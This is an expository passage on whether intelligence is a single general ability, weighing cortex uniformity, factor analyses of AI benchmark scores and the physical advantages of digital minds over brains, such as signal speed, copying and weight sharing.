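Marcus objects to the idea of a uniform cortex mainly because the cortex is so varied. He mentions 700 or 800 types of nerve cell and hundreds of proteins at the junctions between cells, which might allow different kinds of computation. Researchers have also found the wiring between areas to be more complicated each time they have looked more closely. After some forty years of searching, nobody had satisfactorily described the supposed common circuit. He suggests instead that evolution copied an early circuit many times and modified the copies, so that the cortex now consists of related blocks that can each perform several operations.

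Defenders reply that one procedure with different settings and connections is still one procedure. For instance, if cells in one area stay active longer after a signal ends, the same basic circuit might hold a phone number in memory there but only register a sound elsewhere. The brain could adjust such settings through variety in its cells and proteins. Marcus himself accepts that there could be a single, very complicated circuit.

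This reply is reasonable as long as the settings are few. With 20 on-off settings, one procedure would have more than a million versions, and calling it "one" would mean very little. A good test would be whether a single model with a handful of adjustable settings could predict how learning works in many different areas, but no one has described the procedure precisely enough to run this test. For now, the evidence suggests that the sensory areas learn in similar ways, with inborn differences in wiring and probably in settings. The case for including the frontal cortex, which matters most for planning and reasoning, is much weaker.

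### One learning method in machines

In machines, one learning method can certainly work for several senses. A transformer, for example, takes in a series of lists of numbers. For text, each list stands for a word or part of a word. For images, developers can cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square becomes a list of 768 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in every pixel. For sound, each list can stand for a short slice of a recording.

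Training is then much the same in each case. The network makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the network's connection strengths to reduce it. This cycle repeats a vast number of times. Developers still have to choose how to divide the input, what the network should predict and which data to use. The method has built-in assumptions, as any learning method must, but they evidently suit text, images and sound well enough.

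This makes Mountcastle's hypothesis more believable, because it shows that sight and language aren't too different for one procedure to learn both, but it doesn't show that the cortex works this way. Neuroscientists widely doubt that the brain uses backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the adjustments. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the network using the same connection strengths as the forward signals, and real nerve cells have no obvious way to do that. There may be many general learning methods, and the brain may combine several of them.

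### General methods and specialised results

A general learning method does not always produce a general system. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Likewise, one copy of an untrained network could learn to read X-rays and another copy could learn to translate text, with no skill in common.

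Marcus gives an example in which what a network learns is narrow even within a single task. A simple network is trained to copy numbers in binary, which uses only 0 and 1, but it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0. It can get every training example right by always giving 0 as the last digit. Given 0111 (7), it may then answer 0110 (6). The same method would have learned to copy odd numbers if the training examples had included some. A network designed to apply one rule to every digit would have copied 0111 correctly without those examples, since it would have learned from the other digits that a 1 should stay a 1.

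Breadth can also come from the data. In 2014 Marcus said that neural networks were nowhere near understanding natural language. Since then, developers have trained much larger networks on an enormous range of text, and increasingly on images and sound. A single trained model can now write programs, translate and discuss photographs. The general method made this possible, but a model trained the same way on only chess games would have none of these abilities.

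An adult's cortex could be full of specialised areas even if they all developed through the same learning procedure. The finding that damage to the right frontal lobe harms reasoning more than damage elsewhere therefore doesn't rule out a single procedure. Even if there is only one, adults may still use different mechanisms to solve different problems. People can also keep learning after they have specialised, so a surgeon can still take up law. Most AI models stop adjusting their connections when training ends, and can then use new information only while it is in their input or an external store.

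An improvement to a finished chess network would help only with chess. A better learning method could raise performance in every domain, but developers would have to train new systems with it and supply suitable data for each one.

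## Whether AI models have a general factor

Researchers have asked whether AI models, like people, differ along one dimension, so that a model that beats another at programming will usually beat it at chemistry too. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then look for a general factor in the correlations between benchmark scores across models.

These correlations are high. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

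Testing AI models does not automatically produce high correlations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds three factors, with a single factor explaining only 47% of the variance. One benchmark, which in effect rewards models for refusing less, correlates negatively with several that reward refusing harmful requests. A single factor explains more of the variance in tests of ability, even tests of creativity. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explains 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' creativity scores across six domains, and 77% after an adjustment for reasoning ability.

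### Early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed those that seemed to be near-copies of others, and analysed the remaining 591.

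All the correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The correlations averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One reason for the difference is that models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so their scores contain less random error. Even among the shorter tests, though, the correlations averaged 0.63.

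The choice of tests probably matters more. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the twelve came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects. The tests on European and American history correlated at 0.97. People given tests that overlapped this much would also show a very strong general factor.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued earlier that language models may have only "artificial achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and skill. In their 2024 study, the two wrote that the question "remains to be determined", although later writers have sometimes cited the study as deciding for achievement. Factor analysis could not have settled the question, because Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill produced by training on more data depends on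 how much experience a system needed, and a table of finished models' scores does not contain that information.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the factor has changed over time. (He is not the Krakauer who criticised claims about cortical reorganisation.) He collected scores for 39 major models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though only 42% of the table was filled. For four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, he analysed each period separately:

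| Release period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began with reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger networks and more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise, for example by training some models for code or for long chains of reasoning.

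The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance on average, because with so few test-takers some strong correlations appear by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to confirm a second factor.

Krakauer has better evidence from the two middle periods. With a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions included, the first component fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one, with seven models in each. This could be a sign of specialisation, or it could be a result of average scores rising from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink, and small quirks make up a larger share of the remaining differences. Krakauer also compared his results with randomly shuffled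 scores and found one significant factor in both periods, with no sign of a second.

He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. However, removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. When every benchmark has about the same weight, as here, removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five results must then add up to zero, so a positive number on one benchmark requires a negative number on another. If the five benchmarks measured one ability equally well and otherwise differed only by random noise, the remaining correlations would average −0.25.

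Some pairs are harder to explain this way. Competition mathematics and the science questions still correlated at 0.59, whereas school arithmetic and the science questions correlated at −0.80. There may well be smaller groupings beneath the general factor, but 19 models are too few to identify them.

### One dominant factor and many small ones

A larger and more recent dataset gives less reason to think that the general factor is disappearing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026, almost two years after reasoning models arrived. On that leaderboard, 96 configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. By the usual statistical rule, which compares components with those from random data, there was only one factor.

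Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. He was mainly interested in four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps. A simple average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, a small but statistically significant improvement, and three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better than three factors, but those methods predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately overall.

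The two results are compatible. Suppose two models both average 70% on eleven benchmarks, one because it is good at using tools and the other because it knows a lot of science. Their averages predict the same score on a new tool-use benchmark, while a description with several dimensions correctly predicts a higher score for the first. Such differences can improve predictions even if they are too small to count as a separate factor. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar structure in 14 models scored on 950 measures. The first component explains 80% of the variance, and the remaining 20% is too large to be measurement error but is spread over many small components.

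Krakauer and Zhu agree more than their titles suggest, since both find one dominant dimension with some weaker structure underneath. They differ on the trend. Zhu's sample is much better for judging it, although he used different benchmarks from Krakauer and did not analyse each release period separately. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, explaining 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. This support is not fully independent, because they took their scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu.

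### Why some models are better at everything

In a group of children aged 6 to 16, arithmetic scores would correlate with shoe size, because older children have bigger feet and know more arithmetic. Release dates can produce the same kind of correlation among AI models. A model from 2020 is worse than one from 2026 at practically everything, so even unrelated abilities will correlate in a sample that includes models from both years.

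Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. To adjust for this, he predicted each model's benchmark scores from its release date and analysed only how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. He extracted three factors, and the adjustment lowered the first one's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment to his five-benchmark data, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

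So time explains part of the general factor, but a strong factor remains after adjusting for it. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes real progress along with the effect of time, since later models have better data and training methods.

Model size is another likely source of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for model size. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models and found that a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark best described the data. Larger models reliably scored higher on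 the general factor, but size made little difference to most of the benchmark-specific factors, with a knowledge benchmark as the main exception. Models trained to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction following but lower on the one specific to a benchmark of informal reasoning.

Size explains much of the general factor, but that is no reason to dismiss it. Developers can raise a network's scores on many benchmarks by making it larger and training it on more data, so the AI factor, unlike human *g*, has at least one known common cause. However, size, like processing speed in people, can improve many mechanisms at once, so a model may use different ones to answer a history question and to correct a program.

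Most developers train on much the same text from the internet, and a larger network can absorb more of it. It will therefore know more history and more chemistry, even if it stores the two kinds of facts separately and never uses one to work out the other. Scores in the two subjects would then correlate strongly across models without any shared skill.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. A company with a large budget can buy more practice material than a company with a small one, in mathematics, programming and law alike. Their models would then differ along a single dimension that mostly reflected spending. People can prepare for tests too, but nobody designs people from scratch to do well on a particular set of tests.

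Many entries on public leaderboards are also variants of the same few models, so thousands of entries provide much less information than thousands of unrelated test-takers would. The general factor is a poor guide to which model is the very best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by this factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

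### Epoch's index and its second dimension

Old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, since developers stop using a benchmark once most models get nearly full marks. To compare them anyway, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

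expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

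Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at fixing software than the formula predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted, and several Claude models did worse.

The distances between models on the index are also less trustworthy than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because in both cases the size of a gap depends on modelling assumptions. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and make some gaps larger and others smaller.

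Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left after removing the main dimension, which explained about half the variance in this dataset. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models with high values on it were worse at vision and very hard mathematics but good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model takes many steps with tools. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

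Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on apparently unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. The table of scores would look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics.

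The last step of Soares's argument is easier to support in a deep world, though developers with enough money might still reach the same outcome in a contingent one. Researchers could try to distinguish the two worlds by testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained for and checking whether the scores still followed the general dimension. This is hard for outsiders to do because developers rarely disclose their training data.

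### People and models on the same scale

People can't simply be added to Epoch's index as test-takers and compared with models, because Epoch's formula implies that whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. Highly educated people from other fields score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, which is slightly worse than guessing. Average people score about 60% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Many models show the reverse pattern, with high scores on the science questions and low ones on the puzzles. If a model beats a person on science and loses on puzzles, the formula would have to rate the model both above and below the person.

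In 2026 researchers therefore extended the index from one ability to four, and added nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts. In the formula, they replaced C with a weighted sum of the test-taker's levels on the four abilities, using separate weights for each benchmark, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The formula also allows for guessing, so no test-taker is expected to score below 25% on questions with four options. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests.

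Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many different sets of abilities and weights fitted these scores equally well, and repeating the calculation gave different answers. The researchers therefore had to add two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as educated non-experts on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each new model in a family, such as Claude, probably improves on the one before, though the data can outweigh this assumption.

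With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on what the four abilities were, but they still disagreed about where people belonged. This is how the best models compared with people at the end of August 2026:

| Ability | In six runs | In the other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Above every human group |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts | Below average people |
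| Agentic tasks | About level with educated non-experts | Close to passing every human group |

The fourth ability is missing because nobody had run the benchmarks that define it on the leading models. Even the clearest result, on science, partly reflects broad recall across a field, which the benchmarks test more than the ability to do research. People with doctorates in chemistry scored only 43% in their own subject on one of these benchmarks.

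Four abilities predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than one did, even without the extra assumptions. The great majority of the test-takers were models, so the improvement cannot come only from adding people. This is further evidence that models differ from one another in more than one way, as Zhu's predictions and Epoch's second component also suggest.

Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more directly by giving them the same tests under different conditions. In one test, the participant searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The ten models always had a record of their moves, yet several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose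 from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a text description along with the picture, although the text contained no new information.

They also checked whether the same conditions were hard for models and people. The correlations with people were 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about as high as between one person and another. For the other eight models, they were close to zero or negative. The human sample was small, but the mismatch may be shrinking, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models tested.

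The claim that general intelligence is one dimension is therefore roughly true of AI models compared with each other. A model's rank on most benchmarks is a good guide to its rank on the next one. The claim fails when people and models are compared together, because tasks that are easy for one are often hard for the other. A new model could score higher than all earlier models on Epoch's index and still do worse than an ordinary person on a visual puzzle.

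## Biological limits that a machine could escape

The third and fourth steps of Soares's argument are about what is physically possible, not what AI models can do today. The third is that a machine could solve the problems a brain solves, and the fourth is that physics allows much more than humans achieve.

### Problem solving without living tissue

A brain receives signals from the eyes, ears and the rest of the body, and affects the world only through the signals it sends to muscles and glands. A device that always gave the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs would write the same contracts and play the same chess moves, whatever it was made of.

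"Always" includes inputs nobody has tried yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal steps as well as its outputs, would have the memory. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. No method has yet recorded the individual nerve impulses of more than 90% of the cells in any animal's brain at once. But Soares's argument doesn't require an emulation, because a machine could solve the same range of problems without any person's memories and by quite different steps.

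The physicist Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that brains do something no computer can. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose says mathematicians can see this statement is true, so they cannot be following such rules. He suspects that the brain uses undiscovered physics that is not computable.

But Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't see that their own reasoning is consistent, since it sometimes isn't. A computer can also prove that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent. Quantum effects alone would not help Penrose, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system, though sometimes extremely slowly. If he is right, engineers might still build a device that uses the new physics, in which case his argument would count against ordinary computers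 but not against machines in general.

Others object that thinking depends on having a body. Zanichelli and colleagues review the reasons: brains work less well when cut off from sensation and movement, hormones constantly affect them, and people tune their skills to the weight and length of their own limbs. But people can lose limbs, or have part of the inner ear replaced with an implant, and keep their memories and personality. Much of this debate is about how to preserve a particular person, whereas solving problems requires a body mainly as a source of information and a way to act. A machine performing surgery would need hands, but these could be robotic, and it could practise with a simulated body first.

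### Why evolution would stop early

Soares thinks it would be as surprising for humans to be perfect reasoners as for aeroplanes to be unable to fly faster than birds. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring at the time. If a slightly better brain needs so much more food, or makes birth so much harder or growth so much slower, that fewer offspring survive overall, selection won't favour it, even if physics allows it. Selection also works through small changes to what already exists, and no series of small, useful changes has ever turned a nerve fibre into a copper wire.

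Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, suggest that human thought is slow because it didn't have to be faster. Human ancestors lived in surroundings where threats and opportunities changed slowly enough for them to cope. A snail is even slower and does well in its usual surroundings, but it is too slow to avoid cars on a motorway.

The physical limit on computing speed is very high. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in theory carry out 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but this is vastly more than any common estimate for the brain. Evolution did come close to physical limits in some places, though. For example, some cells in the eye respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Humans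 are therefore below the maximum overall, but this doesn't tell us how far below it they are on any particular measure.

### Signal speed and brain size

van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, measured how fast signals travel between parts of the cortex. Their 74 participants had epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes on their brains before an operation. The researchers gave a brief electrical pulse at one place and timed the response at another. In adults, signals along the long connections travelled at about 3 to 6 metres per second, twice as fast as in children. The measurement includes the time the receiving cells take to respond, so the fibres themselves are somewhat faster.

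The thickest fibres may do much better. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports a few human fibres that might carry signals at around 30 metres per second. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gives 120 metres per second as the maximum for nerve fibres. These are the times to cross 10 centimetres:

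| Signal | Speed | Time to cross 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Long connections in the adult cortex | 3 to 6 m/s | 17 to 33 milliseconds |
| Thickest fibres in the cortex | about 30 m/s | 3.3 milliseconds |
| Fastest nerve fibres | 120 m/s | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Light in optical fibre | about 200,000,000 m/s | 0.5 nanoseconds |

Light in an optical fibre travels over 30 million times faster than a signal along a typical long connection in the brain. In real computers, switches and memory can delay a message between two processors by a microsecond or so. This removes much of the advantage, but the message still arrives about 17,000 times faster than it would in the brain.

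Slow signals also limit how large a brain can usefully be. If a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds, a brain with signals moving at 120 metres per second could be at most 60 centimetres across. At the 6 metres per second that van Blooijs and colleagues measured, the limit would be 3 centimetres, which is smaller than a human brain. A machine that sent its signals as light through empty space could be 1,500 kilometres across.

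The size of the skull and the energy available from food also limit the human brain, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. But greater size does not guarantee greater ability. Sperm whales have brains about five times as large as ours, and among people, brain volume correlates only modestly with intelligence test scores.

### Why clock rates mislead

Bostrom compares the peak rate at which nerve cells fire, about 200 times a second, with the 2 billion cycles a second of a modern processor, a rate 10 million times higher. But the brain's nerve cells all work at the same time, and each impulse reaches thousands of other cells, so the difference in rate does not mean that computers think 10 million times faster.

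The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. If each carries one impulse a second on average, and reproducing the effect of an impulse takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, imitating the brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A single processor core that did one operation per cycle would perform only 2 × 10⁹ a second.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses this kind of calculation and three other methods, such as scaling up from programs that do the job of one part of the brain. Carlsmith measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain on every task, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s would be needed.

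| | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's range from modelling the brain's mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Emulating a human brain, depending on the detail required | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ |
| One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 of these chips in xAI's Colossus cluster | about 10²⁰ |

The second row comes from a 2008 study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range in the literature of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says the question has no standard answer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ but warns that any such conversion is rough, because nerve cells do not do arithmetic on stored numbers.

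By this measure, one H100 has between a hundredth of the brain's computing power and a hundred times as much, which is far less than 10 million times. The measure also does not show whether anyone has the software to make a chip do what a brain does.

### A year of thought in nine hours

Clock rates do matter for steps that must happen in sequence. Bostrom points out that the brain can perform little more than a hundred sequential steps in a second, because each takes several milliseconds. A processor can perform a billion in that time. Soares thinks physics would allow a computer to simulate a human brain at thousands of times its normal speed.

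A year has about 8,766 hours, so at a thousandfold speed-up a simulated person would live through a year in 8 hours and 46 minutes. A 40-year career would take just over two weeks. (How much the person could achieve is another matter, since experiments would not speed up too.)

Signal speed would not prevent a machine from running a thousand times faster than the brain. A message that takes 17 milliseconds in the brain would have to arrive within 17 microseconds, and light in optical fibre covers more than three kilometres in that time. The machine would also need a thousand times the brain's computing power, which is about a thousand H100s at full efficiency if a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 100,000 if it needs 10¹⁷.

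The work also has to divide well among the chips. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from *n* processors when a fraction *f* of the work can run in parallel:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the whole job only about 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might still help by letting a machine consider more things at once.

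### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people produce only about 10 bits of information a second. Take a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

People take in information for a task at about the same rate as they act on it, so slow fingers do not explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to roughly 12 bits per second. Rates for other surveyed activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising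 objects.

The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister do not know why a brain with billions of such cells produces so little output. The low output seems related to the fact that people can follow only one train of thought at a time.

The figure depends on what counts as output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, but he objected in The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He said that including them would make the rate vastly higher.

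Someone with a low output rate may still be doing a lot of thinking. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits by choosing one. If the choice takes ten minutes, the output rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second, even though the move may be brilliant.

Machines have no such limit. A language model that writes 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second produces about 2,250 words a minute. That is nearly 190 bits per second by the method Zheng and Meister used for the typist, or about 19 times the typist's speed. The gain is useful but far short of a thousandfold.

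### Copying

Raising and training a person for skilled work takes two or three decades, and Sotala cites estimates of more than $200,000 for raising an American child to 18. The person then has perhaps 40 years to use the training, and much of what they know is lost when they die. Someone with one trained AI model can make another in the time it takes to copy a file. Chips wear out too, but their owner can move the software to new ones.

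The hardware limits how many copies can run at once. If a program as capable as a person needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the 100,000 chips in Colossus could in theory run 100,000 copies. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, the number could be from 10 million down to 1,000.

Copying does not make any individual copy cleverer. Ten thousand copies of a good lawyer could handle ten thousand cases, but they would all have the same blind spots and would not necessarily win a case that the original would lose.

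### Sharing what was learned

Copies can also combine what they learn separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, bases much of his comparison of digital and biological learning on this ability. A brain's connection strengths suit its particular cells, so nobody can transfer them to another brain. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls this kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. A teacher can pass it on only by having a student imitate the teacher's outputs, which is slow.

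Identical digital networks can instead average the changes that training would make to their connections. Suppose two copies both have a connection with a strength of 0.50. After training on different books, one would raise it by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both set the connection to 0.51. They average the changes to every other connection in the same way, so each copy benefits from both books. Developers already train large models this way, with thousands of chips working on different data.

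In the interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* (CEOInterviews), Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. A person speaking at 10 bits per second would need over 3,000 years to convey that much. But this comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the copies cannot learn more from their data than the data contain. A million words of English hold only about 5 million bits, and someone could read them aloud in under five days. The advantage comes mostly from the number of copies. If a thousand copies each read a different million words, a person would have to listen for 12 years without sleep to hear it all.

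In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation". Averaging works well when copies start out identical and combine their changes often, but if two copies learn separately for too long, their average can be worse than either. Bostrom notes that sharing memories directly requires a common format, which two differently built minds would lack. Copies already at work usually have fixed connections, so they mainly share what they find out by writing it down, much as people do.

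### Editing

The third advantage is that people can change software directly. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands of copies of itself, tries a different modification on each, tests them over a long period and deletes the ones that got worse. Doing this with human brains would be impossible, and attempting it would be deeply unethical.

Better methods can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also mentions a "codic cortex", a part of a mind that would perceive the structure of computer code as readily as people see shapes. People lack one and have to work through code line by line.

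Editing could improve the quality of thought more than the other two advantages, but it is also the least certain of the three. Developers can change any connection in a neural network, but with billions of connections they often do not know which changes would help. Sotala acknowledges that improving intelligence could be difficult and slow if it is a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it.

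### Energy, chips and memory

Machines have physical limits too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 chip can use 700. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, however, that costs only 7 cents an hour. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years, the hardware adds about 70 cents an hour. A task that occupies ten chips for an hour would then cost about $8, which is cheap for skilled work, but one that occupies 10,000 would cost almost $8,000. Energy becomes a serious constraint at large scale. A million such chips would need 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, before counting cooling.

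Chips often spend time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that about every two years, peak processing power has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data only 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, this compounds to increases of about 59,000-fold in processing power, 110-fold in memory speed and 29-fold in data exchange speed.

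To write one token, a typical language model has to read all its connection strengths from memory. If these take up 60 gigabytes and the chip can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The chip can serve many users with each reading, which lets it produce far more text in total but doesn't speed up the text for any one user. Designers can speed that up by dividing the model among more chips or making it smaller, but this adds expense or reduces quality.

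Memory also limits brain simulations. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses takes 5 bits to describe, storing them all requires about 60 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a simulation would need nearly 800 of them to store the synapses, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. In 2024 researchers used 14,000 chips to run a simplified model on the scale of a human brain.

### How much data a learner needs

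Humans still have a large advantage in learning from little data, at least for language. Someone who hears three hours of speech a day at 160 words a minute will have heard about 210 million words by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 50,000 times as many.

People also learn from their other senses. At a billion bits per second for 16 hours a day, the eyes alone would take in about 50 petabytes in 20 years, nearly 900 times as much as Llama's training text. But most of this is redundant, and people who are blind from birth learn language and law well without it. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

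People also can't inherit much ready-made knowledge. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human genome holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. The genome could still contain very good built-in assumptions about how to learn, since these can be short.

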